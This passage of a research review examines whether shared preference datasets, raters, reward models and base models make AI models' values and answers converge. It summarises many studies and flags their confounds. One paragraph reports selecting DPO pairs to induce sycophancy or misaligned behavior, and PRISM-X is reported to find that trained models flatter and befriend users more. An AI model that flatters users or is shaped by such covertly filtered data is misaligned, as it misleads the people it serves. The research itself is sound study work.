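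In one experiment, researchers trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or RLHF, for a total of eight combinations. Qwen put more weight on being informative and less on making a good impression than Llama did, with either dataset and either method. UltraFeedback moved both models toward being informative, while HH-RLHF moved both toward kindness, most clearly under DPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

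In this experiment, Qwen and Llama were both kinder when trained on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback, but their profiles remained different. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may have had more influence than the dataset. Their error bars cover different wordings of the question, not repeated training runs, so the relative size of the two effects is uncertain.

The training setup also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Before DPO or RLHF, every model was trained to imitate the chosen answers in its dataset, so some of the difference between datasets may come from this earlier step. All the RLHF runs also used ArmoRM, a reward model whose training data included parts of both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

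That shared reward model may explain one of the clearest cases of convergence. Murthy and colleagues estimated the balance between kindness and information that each language model projected, where 0 is pure kindness and 1 is pure information. Under RLHF, all four combinations of base model and dataset ended near 0.7. Under DPO, Qwen ended near 1 with both datasets, while Llama remained more balanced. Sharing a reward model could therefore make assistants more alike than sharing a dataset does. However, RLHF and DPO also differ in other ways, and the study's other measures didn't converge like this.

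### When the two answers take different sides

Preference data can change an assistant's opinions only if the chosen and rejected answers express different ones. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

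The models' opinions changed most when they learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a ChatGPT model, made replies more neutral. On immigration, for instance, a small Llama model's share of neutral replies rose by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written answers, instead raised its share of supportive replies by 15 points. Developers who use the same example answers may therefore give their assistants similar opinions before collecting any preference labels.

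Further training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, but some were sizable. In one set of UltraFeedback runs, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with RLHF and 27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO, but only 1 with DPO itself.

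The researchers then made 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained models once with the supportive answers labeled as chosen and once with the labels reversed. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen position gained under DPO, for models first trained to imitate WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3B, support chosen | Qwen 4B, support chosen | Llama 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen 4B, opposition chosen |
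|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 84 | 85 | 90 | 62 |
| Immigration | 53 | 56 | 46 | 16 |
| Action on climate change | 44 | 37 | 57 | 8 |

The same pairs moved both base models by similar amounts when the labels favored support, but moved Llama much further than Qwen when the labels favored opposition. Bhatia and colleagues explain that DPO works best when the starting model already gives the chosen position a reasonable probability. RLHF barely moved either model in either direction, probably because its penalty kept them close to their starting points. Reducing the penalty allowed larger changes.

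Training on preference pairs can also give a model a trait that the pairs don't openly promote. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers searched about 740,000 pairs from an earlier Tulu dataset for ones that would encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had a small model from the Allen Institute for AI compare the chosen and rejected answers twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once without. They kept the 25,000 pairs for which the instruction most increased the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one.

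DPO on these pairs made every model tested more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did, even when the model had a different base from the one used to select the pairs. The same method also worked for inducing misaligned behavior. The results show that shared data can shift the behavior of different base models in the same direction, and that how developers filter a dataset can matter as much as which one they download. They don't show that the full dataset teaches sycophancy, because the researchers chose the pairs to have that effect.

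### Two halves of one dataset

Developers who use the same raters but buy separate labels may get different reward models even if their base models are the same. The closest evidence is Anthropic's 2022 test, in which two reward models were trained on separate halves of the same data. Their scores diverged when an assistant was heavily optimized against one of them. This happened with assistants of all seven sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

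Larger reward models were more robust, so the small models in most of the later experiments may exaggerate this problem. The reward models trained on the two halves probably also shared some errors, which the test would miss because both scores would rise together. Anthropic's researchers trained assistants against only one half's reward model, so they didn't check whether using the other half's would lead to different advice.

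Eisenstein and colleagues found that the scores from reward models trained on the same preference data tended to diverge as an assistant was trained against one of them, because the assistant became tuned to that particular reward model. Two developers could therefore download the same dataset, build reward models that give similar scores to most ordinary answers, and still end up with different assistants after heavy training.

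## Experiments that vary who does the rating

Two developers who hire different raters might still get nearly the same reward signal if most people would make the same choices. Sharing raters would then make the signals only slightly more similar. Researchers have tested this by collecting preferences from people in many countries and training models on the preferences of different groups. The results also depend on which answers the raters saw and how the researchers combined their choices, so a difference between two reward signals isn't always due to the raters.

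### Different people, different favorites

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific. They matched samples in the US and UK to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies elsewhere. All participants spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

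The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two on any topic, two on topics that reflected their values and two on controversial topics. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by these ratings and recalculated the ranking for different groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts are probably noise. In random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were hard to separate, so a regional group of that size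 could reorder them by chance.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. A hundred American men made worse picks for the US sample as a whole than a hundred people drawn from that whole sample. A hundred white Americans made good picks for the whole sample but worse ones for its non-white members. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favorite when it appeared beside three others chosen at random.

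In a larger and newer comparison, the raters' age made the most difference. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models, two at a time. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those 55 and over. But participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have been judging answers to different questions.

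### Retraining on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how a model behaves when it is trained on one group's ratings, which rankings of finished models don't show. The 1,095 participants, from the US and Germany, rated answers from the same set, which a single model without safety filtering had written in response to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

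The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had an AI judge score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. These differences were consistent but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between men's and women's ratings.

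One reason may be that people within each group disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore doesn't help much in predicting how that person will rate a given answer.

Preferences might differ more between individuals than between groups. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 took part. The researchers had trained one copy of a Llama model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Without knowing which model was which, each participant compared these two with the original Llama and with a version that was given a written description of that participant.

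| Model | Share of first answers chosen as the favorite |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adjusted to the person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original Llama | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% |

A model trained on the pooled ratings gained about two-thirds of the personalized model's lead over the original. The gap between the two trained models was borderline statistically significant. Both produced more flattery and more attempts to befriend people than the original did. These results suggest that much of what a model learns from preference data is common to many raters, including some tastes that may not be good for them.

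The comparison may understate individual differences, though. The trained models wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much more of its advantage than the personalized one did. Six short conversations also aren't much to learn a person's tastes from. People weren't fully consistent either, and ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

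### Reward models for single countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained separate reward models on PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a "global" reward model that had already learned from broad preference data, and used it in two ways:

- **Filtering** drops the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's rater, leaving the ones that might be distinctive.
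- **Weighting** reduces the influence of a pair when the global model strongly disagrees with the rater. In the basic version, if the global model scores the rejected answer one point higher, the pair gets a weight of 0.37. If the gap is three points, the weight is 0.05.

The weighting is based on a guess that mild disagreements are more likely to be cultural and extreme ones are more likely to be mistakes or outliers. The table shows how often the reward models matched the choices of other raters from the same country, averaged across the seven countries.

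| Starting reward model | No country training | All the country's pairs | Weighting only | Filtering and weighting, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (small) | 58.6% | 62.1% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 61.8% |

Country data clearly helped the small OpenAssistant model. Mexico gained the most, from 51.6% to 67.7% with an untuned version of the method. But for the larger and newer Tulu model, the best average gain was less than half a point. Even the OpenAssistant gains may not reflect culture, because PRISM ratings from any country might have helped. The main comparisons don't include a test of, say, Chile's reward model on Mexican raters, which would help settle this.

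Oh and colleagues also tested the models on "true country-specific" preferences, which they defined as the pairs on which a country's raters disagreed with the global model. They warn that this is a convenient measure and doesn't identify authentic cultural values. A disagreement caused by a rater's mistake or an error by the global model would also count. High accuracy on these pairs can be a bad sign. OpenAssistant models trained with filtering alone got 63% of them right but only 47% of all the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

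*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoided PRISM's small national samples, such as nine people from India and one from Brazil, by using a large international survey of values. Language models turned each respondent's answers into preference pairs. For example, a respondent's views on work and family might become a dilemma with two pieces of advice, one that fits those views and one that doesn't. The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

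Each copy moved closer to its country's profile from a separate study of national cultures, with errors falling by 16% to 28%. But the five copies kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' profiles. The data probably contained most of the missing variation, since a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the generated pairs 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Training the copies to imitate the preferred answers instead of using DPO preserved 30% of the variation. All five copies started from the same Llama model, which may also have kept them alike. So developers with entirely different raters could still end up with similar assistants.

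### Raters can choose only from what they see

Suppose one group of raters values tact and another values candor, and both compare a tactful reply about the wedding speech with a candid one. The score gap in favor of the tactful reply might be 2 for the first group and −2 for the second. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second would then choose the tactful reply.

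Suppose instead that both replies are tactful, but one is much clearer and slightly gentler. Clarity adds 1 to everyone's gap, while gentleness adds 0.2 for the tactful group and subtracts 0.2 for the candid one. The gaps are now 1.2 and 0.8, so 77% and 69% choose the clearer reply. The groups disagree about tact as much as before, but the difference between their choices has shrunk from 76 percentage points to 8. A reward model trained on either group's choices would learn mainly to reward clarity.

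In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that real answers are often this similar. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For each request, participants chose among four answers. In most sets, two answers leaned toward opposite values, one was balanced and one was an ordinary Llama answer. The values came from two well-known dimensions in international surveys, one running from traditional to secular and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression.

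People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of participants' scores fell in that range. The main analysis left out cases in which people chose the ordinary Llama answer, which might make people look further from the models than they are.

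Even when the researchers drew four answers independently from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They call this second method *negatively correlated sampling*, because each answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

To see how much this affects training, Zhang and colleagues kept the rater the same and changed only the answers. The rater was an AI judge instructed to favor one value, such as tradition, in answers to PRISM's prompts. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, fine-tuning a Llama model on its choices barely moved the model toward that value, and the trained model beat the original only about half the time. When the judge chose among four deliberately different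 answers from a single model, the trained model won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labeled the data and scored the results, so the exact rates depend on how that judge scores tradition. But both conditions used the same judge, so the difference between them must come from the answers.

Hiring raters from more countries can't add much variety if the answers they compare all take the same side. Two developers with separate rater pools could also get similar reward signals because their models write similar answers. That wouldn't count as homogenization in the sense used here, because the similarity doesn't come from shared raters.

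Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagree.

### Combining the choices

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters and answers the same and changed how they handled disagreement.

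| Treatment of several ratings for one answer | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement discards most of the data, which may explain why that method did poorly. Comparing the average rating with the first rater's rating is fairer, because each method gives one rating per answer. The gap is 0.083, more than twice the effect of switching between men's and women's ratings. Part of the gap may exist because averaging reduces random error, not because it represents more people's values.

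Combining ratings also means deciding whose wishes count and by how much. Suppose 60% of people would benefit by 1 point from the tactful reply about the speech, and 40% would benefit by 2 points from the candid one. The tactful reply wins a majority vote, but the candid one wins if the benefits are added up, because it averages 0.8 points per person and the tactful one averages 0.6. If one randomly chosen person decides, the tactful reply wins 60% of the time.

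*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rules of all three kinds, along with rules that limit the harm to any one person or group. It proves that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under voting on each question or choosing a person at random. The proofs make the simplifying assumption that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer.

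Two developers could therefore use the same raters and still train different assistants, as long as they know which rater made each choice. PRISM and Community Alignment record this, but the public version of HH-RLHF doesn't, so developers who download it can't weight its raters equally.

### Where it matters who rates

People differ less about whether an answer is useful than about its tone or values. PRISM's participants scored how important various qualities were in an AI model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, and these scores varied fairly little. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, but those scores varied widely. In Ali and colleagues' data, gender, politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on helpfulness ratings, though people in their fifties gave lower ratings. Politics and ethnicity affected ratings of sensitivity and emotional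 awareness, and gender affected ratings of toxicity and stereotyping.

Demographic groups may also make similar judgments about how to behave in everyday situations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among 550 raters, every recorded demographic group chose actions showing particular traits at about the same rate. Similar averages don't rule out disagreement about particular scenarios.

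Ordinary requests can reveal deeper differences between raters if the replies reflect those differences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. One reply draws on the user's faith, and the other says that healing takes time. A religious rater and a secular rater might well choose differently, but they would probably agree if both replies were secular.

Whether raters matter most on openly controversial subjects is less clear. In the PRISM-X experiment, the personalized model's advantage over the original Llama was about the same in controversial conversations as in unguided ones.

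## Comparisons of released reward models and assistants

Released systems usually differ in their raters, base models, data and guidelines. Comparing them shows how similar they are in practice, but it is much harder to tell why than in an experiment, which can hold the raters or the base model constant.

### Ten reward models and the greatest thing ever

In 2025 Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models that they later tested for agency and communion. Nine came from the top 20 on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers measured how similarly each pair of models ranked one-word answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. All the correlations were positive, but they varied a lot.

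The base model explained part of this variation. Christian and colleagues later found that it alone explained 27% of the variance in the differences between rankings. In the 2025 paper, developer, size and position on RewardBench were also each related to similarity when considered alone. In the best-fitting combination, closeness on the leaderboard had a weight of 0.69 and base model a weight of 0.05, and together they explained 80% of the variance.

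The researchers suggest that models close together on the leaderboard have adapted to the same external target. But leaderboard position overlaps with base model and size. The models ranked second, third and fifth all used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and those ranked 10th to 12th all used an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Ten models are too few to separate these causes well, so the 27% does not isolate the base model's contribution. The analysis did not include preference data as a factor, so the remaining 73% does not measure its effect.

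The "Love" and "Freedom" pair showed that models trained on shared preference data can still have different favorites. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the two models would have differed even more if they had been trained on separate data.

Comparing models from different developers doesn't solve this problem, because their data overlap. At least five of the ten models, including the "Love" and "Freedom" pair, were trained on some version of Skywork's dataset. A sixth, ArmoRM, labeled most of that dataset's first version.

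Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users had judged more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, two at a time. The average correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs on average, and a reward model agreed with the users on nearly 65%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

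The reward models resembled one another more than they resembled the website's users. Shared preference data could explain this, but so could learning about the world only through text. The users saw pictures and chose for themselves, and they weren't a representative sample.

One error that the reward models share is more suggestive of common training data. Users ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the reward models ranked it at about 6,600 on average. Common human judgment can't easily explain that gap. Christian and colleagues suspect it comes from harmlessness training, in which the names of social groups appear mostly in bad examples, as some of them do in HH-RLHF. Several developers may have acquired the same flaw from public data, but the researchers didn't trace it to any dataset.

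### Whose opinions score highly

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses opinion surveys to compare seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM (from UltraFeedback's makers) and three from OpenAssistant. The survey data come from PRISM and OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down by 60 social groups.

Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then compared these percentages with a group's real answers using an alignment score, which ranges from 0 for the worst possible match to 1 for a perfect match.

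Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model. Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the largest OpenAssistant model. But the reward models tended to rank demographic groups similarly by alignment. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models aligned best with people from the American South and those with less formal education.

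Reward models with no opinions would all rank groups the same way, so Elle isn't quite right to reason that independent preferences would give every group about the same average rank. Such a model would give both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, and so come out at 50–50. Its alignment would be 0.9 with a group that splits 60–40 and 0.6 with a group that splits 90–10. Seven such models would all rank the more divided group higher, and their rankings would correlate perfectly. Groups with more extreme political views did tend to rank badly, as this explanation predicts.

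The correlation of 0.67 may therefore partly reflect weak preferences rather than shared ones. It also covers all seven models together, without separating those trained on the same data.

### Similar answers from different assistants

The best-known evidence that assistants are alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, 50 times each, and used an OpenAI text-embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

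Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from developers in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues caution that they aren't a matched baseline.

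Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* From the answers of 43 of the original study's models, they selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They did this once by clustering the answers and once by having Claude label the main idea in each.

| Answers compared | Typical similarity |
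|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 |
| Same request, two different models | 0.71–0.82 |

The first two rows are medians from Schaeffer and colleagues, and the last is the range of averages from Jiang and colleagues. Much of the similarity between models evidently comes from answering the same request, which makes the measure a poor test of values. A tactful reply and a candid reply about the wedding speech could easily score 0.7 while giving opposite advice, because they would share a subject, a tone and much of their vocabulary.

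Some convergence remains. When Jiang and colleagues compared one model's answers to the same request, 61% of pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, compared with 20–32% of the different-idea pairs. In a more direct comparison of models, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer.

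The clearest example is a request for a metaphor about time. In the original study's data, 90% of 2,150 answers compared time to a river, and 4.5% compared it to a thief, the next most common choice. Among 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of answers still used the river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models could converge on the comparison by reflecting what people write.

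Answers written by people would help to show whether human habit explains why language models' answers are so alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that a chatbot had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Human habit alone therefore probably doesn't explain the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and training on model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

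They also tested six leading reward models against people. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people judged each of ten pairs. The reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. They conclude that reward models do poorly when alternatives are equally good.

Some of that drop would occur even with a good reward model. Removing the best and worst answers leaves smaller differences to predict, and an average of 25 conflicting ratings is less precise than an average of 25 similar ones. The test compares reward models with people, so it can't show whether the six models favored the same answers.

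### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice questions allow a more definite baseline for chance agreement. Kim and colleagues' second dataset covers 71 models, many of them proprietary, on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

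Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose two unrelated models each choose the most tempting wrong answer 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. They will agree about 54% of the time, even though they share only the question. Jo and colleagues' correction for question difficulty deals with part of this problem.

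Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only 2.2 percentage points in this dataset, compared with 6.6 in the larger one described earlier. Accuracy mattered more, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. A shared developer is also ambiguous evidence, because it can mean that the models share pretraining text, guidelines, raters or preference data.

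A regression on company names can also miss close links, because it counts models from different companies as unrelated. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to preference judgments. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect on the correlation.

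But both errors are measured against the same human rating. If the person was too harsh on a résumé, both models will look too generous. If human and model ratings are equally noisy, the measured errors of two models would still have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models' own errors were independent.

The same problem affects a comparison of three assistants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and lists RLHF as one possible reason. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no and is the same for all three assistants. If half the outcomes were yes, unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.3 would produce an error correlation of about 0.74.

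### Growth and connection in everyday dilemmas

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the values in assistants' advice. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. Each dilemma has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labeled each option with the main value behind it (here, fulfillment and stability), and the researchers grouped these values into four broad ones. Two of the researchers checked 800 of the labels and accepted 92%.

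GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in every dilemma. A value's winning rate is the share of conflicts it wins against each of the other three values, averaged over the three, so 0.5 means it wins as often as it loses. Benevolence and connection had the lowest rate with all three assistants. Exploration and growth clearly beat benevolence and connection. It also beat security and stability, but it was not reliably ahead of achievement and impact. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged.

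The study includes no human choices for comparison, so the neutral rate of 0.5 isn't a human baseline. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may have good reasons to end it, and sensible human advisers might also favor growth over connection in these posts.

Assistants with similar winning rates may still give different advice. If two assistants each chose growth in 60% of dilemmas, independently of each other, they would agree on only 52%. Chen and colleagues compare average rates and don't report how often two assistants chose the same option.

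Press reports link OpenAI and Google to both Surge and Mercor. The reports also name Chinese customers, but not DeepSeek, whose assistant showed much the same pattern. A shared American labeling company is therefore not an obvious explanation for the pattern in all three assistants, although labeling companies also have customers that nobody has named.

### Rival explanations

Four other causes could produce this kind of similarity even if developers shared no preference data, raters or judges.

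Similar pretraining text is one cause of similarities between reward models. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to give common words higher scores. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models on the "greatest" prompt and eight on the "worst" prompt. Controlling for the base model doesn't remove this cause, because Llama and Gemma may have learned from many of the same web pages.

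Assistants may also have similar preferences because developers train them on other models' answers. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, imitating example answers changed models' opinions more than training on the standard preference datasets did, which makes this a serious alternative explanation. An assistant trained on GPT-4o's answers could take on OpenAI's preferences even if its developer never used OpenAI's raters.

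Deliberate conventions are a third possibility. Two companies might each decide that an assistant should stay neutral about elections, for legal or commercial reasons, and hire different people to teach it. Finally, people in general may prefer the same answers.

| Study | Base model or pretraining | Other models' answers | Deliberate conventions | Common human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2025 | Includes base model as a factor | No control | No control | Compares with website users |
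| Elle | No control | No control | No control | Compares with survey answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | No control | No control | No control | Human ratings, but no human-written answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Includes architecture in one dataset | No control | Includes company | Excludes correct answers on test questions |
| Chen and colleagues | No control | No control | No control | No human choices |

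None of these studies includes preference data or labeling companies as a variable. No published study seems to examine whether released assistants that share either one have more similar values, though one may have been overlooked. The closest is Malik and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets, but they trained their own reward models, not released ones, and measured which language models' answers the reward models favored, not which values.

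### The comparison that is missing

Researchers could test open reward models directly. They would first record how many preference pairs, prompts and AI judges any two models share, along with each model's base model, size and accuracy. They would then have all the models score new answers to questions that divide people, such as the one about the wedding speech, and compare which answers each one scores highest.

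As a hypothetical example, suppose that reward models agree on 62% of these choices when they share neither data nor a base model, 66% when they share only data, and 70% when they share only a base model. Sharing data would then add 4 percentage points of agreement, and sharing a base model would add 8. The researchers would need many models, because the 45 pairs formed from ten models still represent only ten separate cases. They would also need human choices on the same questions as a baseline for how much agreement to expect.

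Closed assistants are harder to compare because outsiders would need to know what data each developer bought, when, and under which guidelines. Changes of supplier partly solve this problem. Meta paused its work with Mercor in spring 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still listed as customers in July. If, for example, agreement between Meta's and OpenAI's assistants later fell from 70% to 67%, while agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rose from 70% to 71%, the 4-point difference between these changes might be due to Meta's pause.

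It might also reflect a new base model or a policy change at Meta. The one large Mercor project for Meta that workers have described involved tagging Instagram videos, which may not have affected how Meta's assistant gives advice. A convincing test would therefore require the developers to disclose which purchases supplied preference labels or rubrics.
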